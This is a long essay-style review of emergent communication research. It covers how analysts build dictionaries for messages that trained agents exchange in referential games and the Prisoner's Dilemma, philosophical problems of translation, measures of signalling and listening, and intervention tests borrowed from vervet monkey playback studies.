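The agents that Lazaridou and colleagues trained without any English labels picked the right photograph at least 99 per cent of the time in the basic game. The photographs showed 463 kinds of object, which psychologists had sorted into 20 categories such as mammals and weapons. To find out whether the symbols followed these categories, Lazaridou and colleagues matched each kind of object with the symbol the sender used for it most often. They then calculated purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category for their symbol. Purity ranged from 19 to 46 per cent. This was more than a random assignment of symbols would give, and they took it as tentative evidence that the symbols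 had meanings people would find natural. (With the English naming task added, purity rose to 70 per cent.)

Low purity, however, can mean either that a sender sorted objects badly or that it used too few symbols to match the categories. One type of sender used only two symbols. Purity counts an object as correct only if it belongs to the most common category for its symbol, so objects from at least 18 of the 20 categories counted as errors, however sensibly the sender sorted them. After looking at examples, Lazaridou and colleagues thought the two symbols stood roughly for living and non-living things. Even a perfect code of that kind would have low purity. "Living" wasn't one of the 20 categories, so analysts can go beyond their list, but Lazaridou and colleagues didn't score how well this interpretation fitted.

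Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the game with the other design of sender, which uses more symbols, and examined how the trained agents represented the photographs internally. The agents received the output of a vision network trained to recognise kinds of object, rather than raw images, so their input already grouped things more or less as people do. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar each pair of photographs was in the input, in the sender and in the receiver, and correlated the three sets of similarities. The sender's similarities correlated with the receiver's at 0.98, but both correlated with the input's at only 0.33.

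Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender. For photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone, similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94. These pairs were among those that changed most, but photographs of the same kind of object also became less similar on average.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise, which contains no objects. The agents still succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Lazaridou and colleagues had also designed a harder game to push the agents towards meanings like "dog". In it, the two agents see different photographs of the same kinds of object. Agents trained on that game scored 87 per cent on noise, slightly better than the 83 per cent they scored on the game itself.

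The agents had apparently learned to compare the two images on some low-level feature, so a symbol might mean something like "the one with more of this", which no noun would translate. Bouchacourt and Baroni report that the sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99 per cent of noise pairs when they swapped the target. This is weaker evidence for comparison than it looks, because a sender with dozens of separate names for images would also change its symbol most of the time. The agents' success on noise also doesn't prove that they ignored objects in photographs, since a network could rely on different features in the two cases. Still, that success and the similarity scores together make object names a poor guess for these symbols. Bouchacourt and Baroni did not report on the two-symbol sender, so their results don't directly test the "living" and "non-living" gloss.

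Later work raised the question of how much the vision network had contributed. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) notes that such studies usually relied on fixed, pre-trained networks, and varies the agents' vision instead. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), agents that had to learn to see from raw pixels developed unstable codes that depended heavily on the game. In one game they used 1,068 different messages for 3,000 objects. When the researchers changed the agents' viewpoints so that an object's location was less useful to mention, the agents used only eight messages, mostly about colour.

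Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, did without photographs. One agent saw an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each with four possible values. The other had to find out two of these attributes, and could ask two questions of one symbol each. The researchers tried three versions of the channel, and the agents reached perfect scores in training with all of them:

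| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Code that developed | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Each object has its own pairs of symbols, and the questions hardly matter | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | An answer symbol changes its meaning with the question and the round | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4, with no memory between rounds | Each question symbol asks for one attribute, and each answer symbol gives a value of it | 74.4% |

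In the first version, the answering agent could describe a filled red triangle with 14 and then 31, or with 40 and then 1. None of these numbers meant "red". The second version had exactly as many answer symbols as attribute values, but the agents did not use one symbol for each value. Only the third code would suit a dictionary with an entry for each symbol, and even there, 1 means "blue" in reply to a question about colour and "triangle" in reply to a question about shape.

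Kottur and colleagues obtained this readable code by fitting the channel to their own list of attributes, with three question symbols for three attributes and four answer symbols for four values. Human categories can also enter the dictionary this way, which is easy to miss because vocabulary size looks like a technical setting. Peters and colleagues likewise warn that encouraging agents to communicate does not automatically give their language the features of human language.

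These results do not carry over directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a round of the game has only two moves and a history, while a photograph has thousands of features that agents might use. Agents in the game have fewer alternatives to the analyst's categories, but they still have some.

### A wrong label with a good score

Suppose two agents train on joint reward with the textbook payoffs. An English speaker would call a round in which one player exploits the other a failure of cooperation, but these agents learn only from the total, which is 6 points for mutual cooperation, 5 for exploitation and 2 for mutual defection. Exploitation is nearly as good for them as mutual cooperation and much better than mutual defection. Suppose they therefore send message 7 when the last total was at least 5, and message 4 when it was 2.

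An analyst labels each of 1,000 rounds by whether both agents cooperated in the round before. Both had cooperated before 800 of the rounds, only one before 60, and neither before 140. The agents send 7 if at least one of them cooperated and 4 if neither did, so they send 7 in 860 rounds. "You and I both cooperated" is true in 93 per cent of those rounds and never true when they send 4. The analyst's label therefore matches the symbol in 940 rounds, and most people would accept "you and I both cooperated" as the translation of 7. All of the evidence that 7 instead means "at least one of us cooperated" is in the 60 rounds that came after only one agent had cooperated.

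The wrong gloss also scores higher as the one-sided rounds that count against it become rarer. If further training cuts these rounds from 60 to 10, and the rest are still mutual cooperation or mutual defection, the wrong gloss will be correct 99 per cent of the time. The third premise is therefore true even in a game with only two moves, and it causes the most trouble when agents have settled into a routine.

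### Quine's translator and Davidson's

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that more evidence would not remove the difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his thought experiment, in which a translator meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses "rabbit", and checks by asking "Gavagai?" when other rabbits appear, and when an owl does. The guess passes every test, but so does "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one.

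The translator could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine replied that this helps only if the translator already knows that the native expression means "is the same as" rather than "is part of the same rabbit as". Philosophers disagree about whether this reply succeeds. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that choosing a theory of nature settles the facts about trees, but two translators who agree on all of that theory can still translate differently.

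The worry about Prisoner's Dilemma dictionaries is mostly more ordinary than Quine's. When only one player cooperated, "someone cooperated" is true and "both cooperated" is false, so observing the messages sent in those rounds can decide between the two translations. A closer counterpart to Quine's rival translations, which always apply in the same situations, would be "I am about to play C" and "I am not about to play D". No experiment could distinguish those two, and engineers would have no need to.

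In a passage reproduced in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), a set of course readings, Quine says that translators rely on empathy. They imagine themselves in the speaker's place and avoid translations that would give the speaker absurd beliefs, presuming that the speaker's mind is much like their own. They can then hope for "better and worse manuals rather than flatly right and wrong ones". An analyst who translates a message as "cooperation" because a person would say it at that point relies on the same presumption. The presumption is sensible for human speakers who share the translator's surroundings, but there is much less reason to make it about two small networks that have only ever encountered a payoff table.

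Quine's student Donald Davidson made this principle of charity central to interpretation. What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, so an interpreter can often adjust either one. If someone calls emeralds "blue", they may use "blue" to mean green, or they may be wrong about emeralds. Davidson thought either choice could work if the interpreter applied it consistently, and that the only guide was charity, which means interpreting speakers so that their behaviour is as intelligible as possible.

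In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the analyst has a similar choice between revising a message's meaning and calling the sender dishonest. If agent A sends 7 and then defects, 7 may not mean "I will cooperate", or A may have been lying. An analyst who can call every exception a lie can defend any translation against any log. Liu's "feigning defection to ultimately cooperate" also explains a mismatch by a hidden intention. To limit this freedom, the analyst needs evidence of deception that doesn't depend on the translation, for instance that B usually cooperates after 7 and that A gains by defecting when B cooperates.

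David Lewis added further constraints on interpretation, including that the interpreter should assume speakers assert only what they consider very probably true. This is a reasonable starting point for human conversation but a bad one for self-interested players in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because the sender gains from its partner's cooperation whatever it plans to do itself.

### The objection to dictionaries as such

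Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, question the form of a dictionary as well as its words. They argue that research on emergent communication has stalled because it treats meaning as a mapping from symbols to things. They trace this habit partly to Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which is about reproducing a message at the other end of a channel, and partly to the way later writers read Lewis. By their count, Lewis's *Convention* uses "coordination" 138 times and "information" 11 times, while Brian Skyrms's 2010 book on signals uses "coordination" 7 times and "information" 358 times. They would rather start from what agents do together over time and ask how signals influence it.

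A mapping from messages to moves can miss how players use a message. Suppose the temptation payoff is 7 instead of 5. Two players who take turns defecting then average 3.5 points per round each, while steady cooperation earns them 3. (Many definitions of the repeated game rule out such payoffs for this reason.) If A sends message 7 to mean "your turn", then plays C while B plays D, a table that pairs messages with the sender's moves will translate the message as "cooperation" and match A's move every time. But B responds to the message by defecting, and both players use it to keep track of whose turn it is to defect, which neither "cooperation" nor "defection" describes.

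This is a good objection to dictionaries that allow one word per symbol. It is weaker against longer entries, since "sent by the player who gives way this round" would describe the use of 7 quite well. Zubek and colleagues also have a larger aim: to explain how anything like human language could arise among agents with bodies in a shared environment. A mapping may be enough for an operator who only has to read the log of a two-move game.

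### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a gloss can be a good summary without matching any concept inside the agents. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that beliefs and desires are real as patterns because they let an observer predict a complicated system without following all of its parts. Davidson similarly compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same real temperature. If "cooperation" helps an operator predict what A will do next, the operator doesn't need to know how A's network produces that action.

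I see no fault in this as a defence of using summaries, but they can fail outside the conditions they came from. "The answering agent reports the object's attributes" would have flawlessly summarised all three codes in Kottur's experiment during training. It would have been a poor guide to the first code on new objects, where that code failed about three quarters of the time.

Another reply is that the distinction between C and D is not arbitrary. Only the two players' moves affect the payoffs in a round of the plain game, so the distinction puts pressure on any agent that learns from them. The agents that Bouchacourt and Baroni studied faced no comparable pressure from pictures of animals and weapons, because they could succeed without recognising any objects. Lewis's later work gives this reply some philosophical support. He held that when several meanings fit a speaker's behaviour, the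 most natural one is correct. On this view, "green" means green, not "green until some future date and blue afterwards".

This is a strong reason to include C and D among the labels, but it doesn't make them the only natural ones. The payoffs also distinguish four outcomes, and joint reward separates rounds in which someone cooperated from rounds in which nobody did. A distinction can also affect the payoffs without appearing in the messages. The reply supports "cooperate" only as the name of a row, without the goodwill that the everyday word suggests.

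The most practical reply is to run experiments, which can often separate rival glosses. Testing agents on noise images did more to undermine the reading of symbols as object names than counting more symbols and photographs could have. In the joint-reward example, a researcher could arrange more one-sided rounds and see whether the agents send 7 or 4 after them. Some rival glosses, like Quine's, would survive every such experiment, but they make no difference to anything an operator could observe.

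These replies refute the claim that every gloss is a projection and none is better than another, but they don't rule out rival glosses that nobody tried. If an analyst tests only "cooperation" and "defection", or if the log has hardly any rounds in which other labels would disagree with them, a high score is weak evidence of which distinction the agents draw. An analyst could make this limitation visible by listing in the dictionary the alternative glosses considered for each message and the number of rounds that distinguished them, which would be 60 for the joint-reward example.

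## Messages that predict a move but influence no one

An analyst can label a message correctly even if it has no effect on the other agent. If agent A sends message 7 before every C and message 4 before every D, NPMI and Concept Best Matching both give the labels "cooperation" and "defection" a perfect score. This holds even if partner B ignores the channel, because both scores depend only on A's messages and moves.

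In a single round of the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, B has no use for a forecast, because one move is best for B whatever A does, whether B maximizes its own reward or the joint reward. A can still send accurate forecasts that B ignores. Garrido-Merchán points out that if the listener ignores the channel, every message has zero influence and the sender is indifferent between them. An accidental link between A's messages and A's moves therefore doesn't lower A's reward, and training creates no pressure to remove it.

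### Measuring the two halves of communication

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) splits communication into two parts. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if receiving some message from another agent, rather than an empty one, changes its behaviour.

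The usual measure of signalling about moves is speaker consistency, which Natasha Jaques and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. In its simplest form, it is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next move a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) × log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m)) ]

Speaker consistency is the average PMI of messages and moves, weighted by how often each pairing occurs. In the 1,000-round log with messages m1, m2 and m3, A's speaker consistency is 0.32 bits.

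One could try to measure listening by putting the partner's move into the same formula, but the resulting score, called instantaneous coordination, can miss it. Suppose B does best to copy A's move in half of the rounds and to do the opposite in the other half. A announces its move truthfully, and B always makes the best move in response. Over the whole log, B plays C and D equally often after each message, so the score is zero even though B relies on every message.

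A positive score does not seem to be sufficient evidence of listening, though Lowe and colleagues accept it as such. Suppose A and B both play C if their last moves were the same and D if they were different, with occasional errors so that both cases keep coming up. If A also sends 7 in the first case and 4 in the second, B's move will follow A's message almost perfectly, even though B is responding only to the last round's moves.

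The causal influence of communication, or CIC, avoids both mistakes because the experimenter changes the message. For one situation, the experimenter feeds the receiver's network each possible message in turn, keeps everything else fixed, and records the probability of each move:

CIC = average over situations of Σ p(m) × p(a | m) × log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ]

Here a is the receiver's move, p(a | m) is its probability when the message is m, and p(m) is the probability that the sender would send m in that situation. Suppose A sends 7 and 4 equally often, and B plays C with probability 0.9 after 7 and 0.5 after 4. B then plays C with probability 0.7 overall, so its move has 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the message reduces this to 0.73 bits on average, so the causal influence is 0.15 bits.

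Because the formula weights each message by p(m), it gives zero if A always sends 7 in some situation, even if B would have reacted strongly to a 4. To measure how B would react to unused messages, an experimenter has to give every message some weight.

### The experiment with matrix games

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which each player had two, four or eight possible moves. Both agents could see the full payoff table. One agent sent a message, the other saw it and replied, and then both moved at the same time. Messages were cheap talk, and the agents had four, six or ten to choose from, always two more than the number of moves. Each agent learned from its own payoff using REINFORCE and had no memory of earlier rounds.

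In the first experiment, the payoffs stayed the same throughout training. One game was a Prisoner's Dilemma with textbook payoffs except for a temptation of 4. The agents averaged 1.001 points, which means they defected almost every time, and speaker consistency was 0.000. They also did not learn to communicate in Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to go out together but prefer different events, even though messages could help the players agree on one. Lowe and colleagues suggest that when the payoffs never change, agents find it easier to adapt directly to each other's habits.

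The second experiment used new random payoffs in every round to make the other agent's move harder to predict. In the games with two moves, speaker consistency rose to 0.202 nats (0.29 bits), compared with 0.001 nats for random messages. This was nearly as high as in the 1,000-round log. Two other common measures, the entropy of the messages and how closely each message was tied to one concept, also suggested that the agents were communicating. Because the payoffs changed every round, neither move could mean "cooperate", but an analyst could still have translated the messages fairly well as "row 1" and "row 2".

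Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training with scrambled messages. Each agent still produced a message, but its partner received a random one instead, so the original could not influence anything. Speaker consistency was 0.198, practically the same as before.

| Version of the experiment | SC, 2 moves | SC, 4 moves | SC, 8 moves | Average payoff, 2 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
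| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks for messages and moves | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

They also measured causal influence in the normally trained agents. In the games with two moves it averaged 1.408, just above the lowest possible score of 1.386, the natural logarithm of the number of messages (4). Speaker consistency in those games was 0.202. In the larger games the lowest possible scores were 1.792 and 2.303, the logarithms of 6 and 10, and the averages were 1.797 and 2.303. By the formula above, a message without influence should score zero, so the published figures seem to include a constant that the printed formula lacks. If so, the average influence in the smallest games was 0.022 nats, about 3 per cent of the maximum possible for a choice between two moves.

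The average may hide a few games where messages mattered. In 89 per cent of the smallest games, the score was within 2 per cent of the floor. If the other 11 per cent account for the whole excess over the floor, the influence in those games averaged about 0.2 nats. But the last column of the table shows that this influence brought the agents no measurable benefit.

### Where the correlation came from

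Each agent had a single network, whose shared layers turned the payoff table into a list of numbers called features. One output layer turned these features into probabilities for the moves, and another turned the same features into probabilities for the messages.

To choose well, the network has to produce different features for payoffs that call for different moves. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is one feature, which is +1 when the agent is about to play row 1 and −1 when it is about to play row 2. The message layer multiplies this feature by one weight per message, and the agent is most likely to send the message with the highest result. If the four messages have random weights of 0.7, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.9, the first message has the highest result, 0.7, when the feature is +1. When the feature is −1, the signs flip and the fourth message has the highest result, 0.9. The agent therefore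 tends to send different messages before different moves, even though the message layer's weights are untrained.

The last two rows of the table support this explanation. Agents whose message output never received any training still had high speaker consistency, while agents with separate networks had little. Lowe and colleagues say that the effect disappears completely with separate networks. This slightly overstates the result for the games with four moves, where about a quarter of the effect remained.

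It is less obvious why the receivers ignored messages that did carry information about the sender's move. Lowe and colleagues trained networks to predict an agent's move from what its partner could see, with and without the message. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce the networks' accuracy. Both agents could see the payoffs, which already revealed roughly as much about the move as the message did.

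*The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) found a similar effect of redundancy in robots whose controllers evolved to search for food. When the robots had a compass pointing to the food, their signal disappeared. In two of three runs without the compass, the robots developed a signal that others used. Three runs are very few, but the comparison suggests that experimenters who want agents to communicate should give the sender information the receiver lacks. In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such information is each player's own next move.

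Lowe and colleagues got similar results in a repeated version, where agents remembered the moves and messages of the last five rounds and learned with a different algorithm, A2C. When agents had two moves to choose from, speaker consistency was 0.169 in normal training, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks. But the payoffs still changed at random every round, so this was not a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the results don't show whether messages could help agents reciprocate in one.

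Lowe and colleagues conjecture that this accident can happen wherever messages and moves come from shared layers, which is a common design, but they do not claim that it happens often. In Liu's experiment, the decoding rule linked messages to moves, so no shared layer was needed.

### When almost every move is the same

The speaker consistency of 0.000 in the fixed Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence about the messages, because the agents nearly always defected, so there was almost nothing to predict. Speaker consistency cannot exceed the uncertainty in an agent's moves, which is 1 bit if the agent plays C and D equally often but only about 0.08 bits if it plays one of them 99 per cent of the time.

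In 1,000 rounds of this kind, A cooperates 990 times and defects 10 times. Any message that A sends without regard to its next move will precede cooperation about 99 per cent of the time, so "cooperation" looks like an accurate translation of every such message. If A sends one of these messages 100 times, there is about a 35 per cent chance that it will precede only cooperation. If A has settled on a single message, as Liu's agents nearly did, that message also precedes all ten defections. More rounds like these would not help to confirm the translation.

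Even rare defections can be strong evidence that messages predict moves, if the messages vary with them. Suppose A sent message 4 before each of its ten defections and message 7 in the other 990 rounds. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten rounds out of 1,000, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the match. An analyst should look first at what A sent in those ten rounds.

A dictionary also needs to predict moves more accurately than always guessing the most common move. In the earlier log, where A cooperated in 600 of 1,000 rounds, always guessing C is right 60 per cent of the time. Guessing C after m1 and m2 and D after m3 is right 76 per cent of the time, which removes 160 of the 400 errors. For the agent that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, a dictionary that translates every message as "cooperation" is right 99 per cent of the time but removes no errors, so it is a much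 worse forecaster than the first dictionary despite its higher accuracy.

This comparison can be too strict when the rare move is the one that matters. Suppose the agent with ten defections sends 4 in 20 rounds and defects in six of them, then sends 7 in the other 980 rounds and defects in four of those. C is still the best guess after either message, so the dictionary removes no errors. Yet the chance of defection is 30 per cent after a 4 and 0.4 per cent after a 7, which an operator would want to know. Mutual information reflects this difference. It is only 0.026 bits, but that is about a third of the 0.08 bits available. It makes sense to report both comparisons, and to give the mutual information as a share of the maximum possible.

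Tests of listening have the same difficulty, because a receiver that always makes the same move shows no response to anything. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models exchange sequences of ten numbers before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games. They planned 96 tests for each kind of message, covering different models, games, assigned personalities and number formats. In single-round play, they could run only 53 to 60 of the 96, because in the rest the moves never varied or there was too little data. One model, Mistral Large, mostly followed its assigned personality, cooperating nearly always if it was "cooperative" and nearly never if it was "selfish".

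### What recent studies report

When Lowe and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019, most measures in use detected signalling, and only one, instantaneous coordination, was meant to detect listening. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report listening more often but measure it in different ways. Liu's Prisoner's Dilemma study tests only whether codes correlate with moves, so it offers no separate evidence of listening.

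Researchers often compare rewards with and without a communication channel. *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) measures positive signalling as the correlation between an agent's messages and its observations, and checks whether the channel is useful by comparing success with and without communication. Lowe and colleagues regard a gain in reward as a strong sign of communication, provided the researcher trains both versions from scratch. Switching off the channel after training is less reliable, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful.

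Garrido-Merchán is more cautious, because agents may ignore the messages and coordinate by other means. Even if the agents do benefit from the channel, that may not support a translation of the messages. Two agents could use a random message as a coin toss to decide whose turn it is to give way. Both would benefit from listening, even though the message carried no information about what its sender had seen or planned.

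Some studies keep the names of the measures but change the calculations. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on both speaking and listening for simulated predators that hunt prey. It measures listening by the gain in reward from communication, and also shows an agent that cannot see the prey turning around as soon as a partner reports finding it. It defines "speaker consistency" as the similarity between messages that accompany the same type of event. By that definition, an agent that always sent the same message would be perfectly consistent, but it would score zero on the original measure.

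The most direct evidence that messages influence the receiver comes from language models that send each other internal numerical states instead of text. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), replacing the fact the sender had to pass on changed the receiver's answer in 89.4 per cent of cases, and the answer matched the new fact in 72.9 per cent.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, adapted all three of the ideas in Lowe's paper (signalling, listening and causal influence) to channels of this kind. Their work also shows that a reward comparison can make a receiver seem to ignore messages when it is responding to them. On a set of school mathematics problems, adding the channel lowered one small model's accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point, because two larger, opposite effects nearly cancelled out. A message about a different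 problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing it with the message about the right problem recovered 5.17 of them. Zhang and Emu also reviewed seven proposals for such channels and judged that three had partly tested the effect of changing the message and four had not tested it at all.

The closest recent test in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself is by Buscemi and colleagues. They measured the mutual information between a receiver's move and the most frequent number in the message it received, then compared this with the mutual information after shuffling messages between games. In single-round play, the link was significant in 21 of 60 tests when the models were instructed to send a message, and in none of 53 when a computer inserted random numbers. About three in 60 would be significant by chance. The link was also significant in 23 of 57 tests when the models were told only to output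 random numbers, even though nobody had framed those numbers as a message.

These results pool all four games and show correlations, not the effects of changing a message. Buscemi and colleagues argue that in a single round, with no history and fixed personalities, the link must come from the message. But for the player who writes first, the link could also come from its own numbers. Its partner sees those numbers before replying, and both players see both sequences before they move. If the first player's numbers affect its own move and the partner tends to echo them, that move will correlate with the reply even if the first player ignores the reply. The random numbers do not rule this out, because they do not echo the first player's numbers. This problem does not arise for the player who writes second, so separate results for the two players would make the evidence of listening easier to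 judge.

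## Testing a gloss by intervention

A log of messages and moves cannot show what a player would have done if it had received a different message, so an experimenter has to intervene to find out. When a message seems to go with some fact, Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the fact to see whether the message changes, then changing the message to see what follows. Biologists were testing animal calls in a similar way long before neural agents existed.

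### Playback experiments with vervet monkeys

*Bioacoustic Field Research* recounts that in 1890 Richard Garner recorded capuchin and rhesus monkeys on an early phonograph, then played the calls to other monkeys in the zoos of Washington and New York. The best-known playback experiments came in 1980, when Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recorded alarm calls to wild vervet monkeys in East Africa. *The Indexical Voice* quotes their finding that the monkeys ran into trees when they heard leopard alarms, looked up for eagle alarms and looked down for snake alarms. No predator was nearby, so the calls themselves must have caused these reactions.

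A playback experiment shows what a call makes listeners do, but not when monkeys give the call. Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015), including Cheney and Seyfarth, examined this second question in *Vervets revisited*. They measured the sound of 235 calls that 24 females had given to predators. A statistical procedure identified the kind of predator from the sound alone 98.7 per cent of the time. When they added similar-sounding calls from fights within and between groups, accuracy across all contexts fell to 71.4 per cent. The "snake" call also occurred in fights between groups, and the "eagle" call in fights within them. Those two glosses had looked precise partly because the first comparison included only calls given to predators.

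Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, tested a bark that male vervets in South Africa give both to predators on the ground and in fights between groups. Each of eight females heard the same recording twice, once while her group was in a fight that she was staying out of, and once when there was no fight. During fights, the females spent less time looking towards the loudspeaker and were less vigilant. None was startled, compared with half when there was no fight. Their responses did not detectably differ between barks recorded in response to predators and barks recorded during fights.

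No female ran for a tree in any of the 16 trials, so "leopard" would be a poor gloss for this bark on its own. Its meaning seems to depend on what the listener already knows. The evidence is thin, with only eight listeners and two recordings of a single male. But the design suits the Prisoner's Dilemma well, because a message in that game may also have a different effect after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

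### Changing the message

The crudest way to change a message is to remove it, usually by feeding the receiver zeros. This can mislead, because a network that received a message in every round of training has never been given zeros. Suppose B's network represents message 7 as (1, 0) and message 4 as (0, 1). It doubles each number, adds the results and subtracts 1, and a higher total makes B more likely to play C. Either message gives a total of 1, which the logistic function converts to a 73 per cent chance of C. Removing the message gives (0, 0), a total of −1 and a 27 per cent chance. B's behaviour therefore changes a great deal when the message is removed, even though B responds identically to both messages. Lowe and colleagues' formal definition of positive listening compares a message with zeros, so it would count B as listening. Their causal-influence measure compares messages with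 one another, so it correctly gives zero.

A safer replacement is a real message from another round. Zhang and Emu did this with language models that exchange internal states. On one set of mathematics problems, adding the channel raised a small model's accuracy by 15 percentage points. A message about a different problem from the same set still raised it by 8.33 points, so only 6.67 points came from having the right content. If they had compared the channel only with silence, they would have attributed all 15 points to the content.

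Testing a receiver with no message may also fail to show how closely it follows the messages it gets. In one task in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, the receiver was right 100 per cent of the time with the correct message and 9.8 per cent of the time with none. With a message from another example, it was never right, apparently because it followed that message.

Swapping messages can also test whether two messages are synonyms. If a dictionary glosses both 7 and 9 as "cooperation", and B responds to that content, B should respond the same way to either one after the same history. A clear difference refutes the claim that they are interchangeable. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a receiver that ignores the channel responds the same way to every message. The test therefore needs a third message, with a different gloss, that changes B's move.

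Biologists have to test indirectly whether two calls are synonyms. They play one call until the listeners stop reacting, then play the other. If the listeners still don't react, they seem to treat the two as carrying similar information. Price and colleagues report that vervets responded this way to some of the different-sounding calls they give in fights between groups. Repetition doesn't weaken a trained network's response to a message if the network has fixed weights and no memory, so an experimenter can compare its responses to two messages directly.

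Changing one symbol at a time can show which part of a message matters. If the first symbol of a two-symbol message is supposed to report B's last move and the second to announce A's next one, then changing only the second should affect only what B expects A to do. But the altered message may be one that A never sends, which would make it unfamiliar input, as silence is. A symbol's meaning may also depend on its neighbour, as in most of the codes in Chen's model. It is therefore better to test every combination and note which ones A uses.

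Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, reports a causal test of this kind, which replaced a symbol while holding the receiver's state fixed. Liu presents the test as a demonstration in a task designed for the purpose and does not claim that the symbols have a meaning in natural language. This restraint is sensible, because a successful replacement shows that the receiver uses the symbol but does not show which English word, if any, fits it.

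### Changing the history, the partner or the rounds

As a counterpart to the experiment with the barking male, an experimenter could hold the message fixed and change the history. B would receive message 7 after a round of mutual cooperation, and again after A has just defected. If B plays C in the first case and D in the second, "I will cooperate" may still be the right gloss, since B may believe the message and retaliate anyway. But a dictionary that listed only one response to 7 would be wrong. The experimenter could also pair a message with a history that conflicts with it. *Meaning attribution in the West African green monkey* describes such a design, in which monkeys saw a model of a leopard or a snake before hearing a call that either matched it or conflicted with it.

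Editing the sender's record of past moves tests glosses about the past. If 7 means "you cooperated last time", then changing B's last move from C to D in A's record should stop A from sending it. If A still sends 7, the gloss is wrong. If A sends a different message, the gloss could still be right, but so could "I will cooperate", since the edit may also have changed A's next move. If A still plays C after the edit, "I will cooperate" is ruled out.

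Pairing A with a new partner tests whether a gloss holds beyond the pair that produced it. Levy and colleagues found that separate training runs tend to produce different codes, so a partner from another run will often misunderstand A. Such failures limit where the dictionary applies but don't make the gloss wrong for the original pair. Success with a new partner can also be uninformative. In Liu's Prisoner's Dilemma, agents from different runs would agree on which messages count as cooperation because the same program decodes them all.

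Testing the dictionary on held-out rounds, which the analyst didn't use when compiling it, takes the least work of any test and is the easiest to do badly. The analyst has to finalize the dictionary before looking at those rounds. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) specifies a battery of tests on 10,000 held-out episodes, with the agents' networks frozen and stated pass marks. One test requires that messages carry less than 0.01 bits about the context once the sender's state is known. A stated pass mark prevents a researcher from deciding afterwards that a mediocre score was good enough.

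Liu compiled lists of rules, such as "in this condition, take this action", from the logs of eight separately trained agents. On average, two agents shared 56 per cent of the rules found for either of them. Yet in new states the agents chose the same action only 51.4 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A large overlap between two agents' dictionaries is therefore poor evidence that the agents will behave alike.

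The other failure occurred because the agents sampled actions from their probabilities during training but always took the most probable action in the test. On one task, a method that combined the agents' rules by confidence did worse than picking among the rules at random. It did better than random after Liu rebuilt the rules from agents that always took the most probable action. A dictionary compiled while agents are still exploring may fail in the same way after training ends.

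Even perfect predictions of A's moves in held-out rounds would not show that B listens.

### Sending the dictionary back to the receiver

Lipinski and colleagues also used their dictionary of numbers and positions to send messages to the trained receiver. They chose an entry at random, generated a situation that it described, and gave the receiver the entry's message without involving the original sender. When they composed a message from parts, they combined one that stood for a number with one that stood for a position. If the dictionary were worthless, the receiver would pick the target from its five candidates 20 per cent of the time.

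| Message from the dictionary | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole message for a special position, such as "begin" or "end" | 90% | 94% |
| Whole message about a number and its position | 36% | 37% |
| Part for a number, with the position part replaced by 0 | 22% | 28% |
| Parts for a number and a position combined | 30% | 78% |

The first row is strong evidence for the glosses of "begin" and "end". The receiver responded to them almost exactly as the dictionary predicted, which would be very unlikely if the glosses were wrong. The whole messages about numbers did better than chance but still failed nearly two thirds of the time.

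The average of 30 per cent for composed messages is harder to interpret because its standard deviation is 21 percentage points. Similar results would occur if about one dictionary in six worked very well and the rest did no better than chance. The third row was a control. The receiver can make little use of a number without knowing where the target lies in relation to it, so accuracy should drop without the position part, and it did. But 0 may not have been a neutral filler, since at least one pair of agents used it as a symbol in its own messages.

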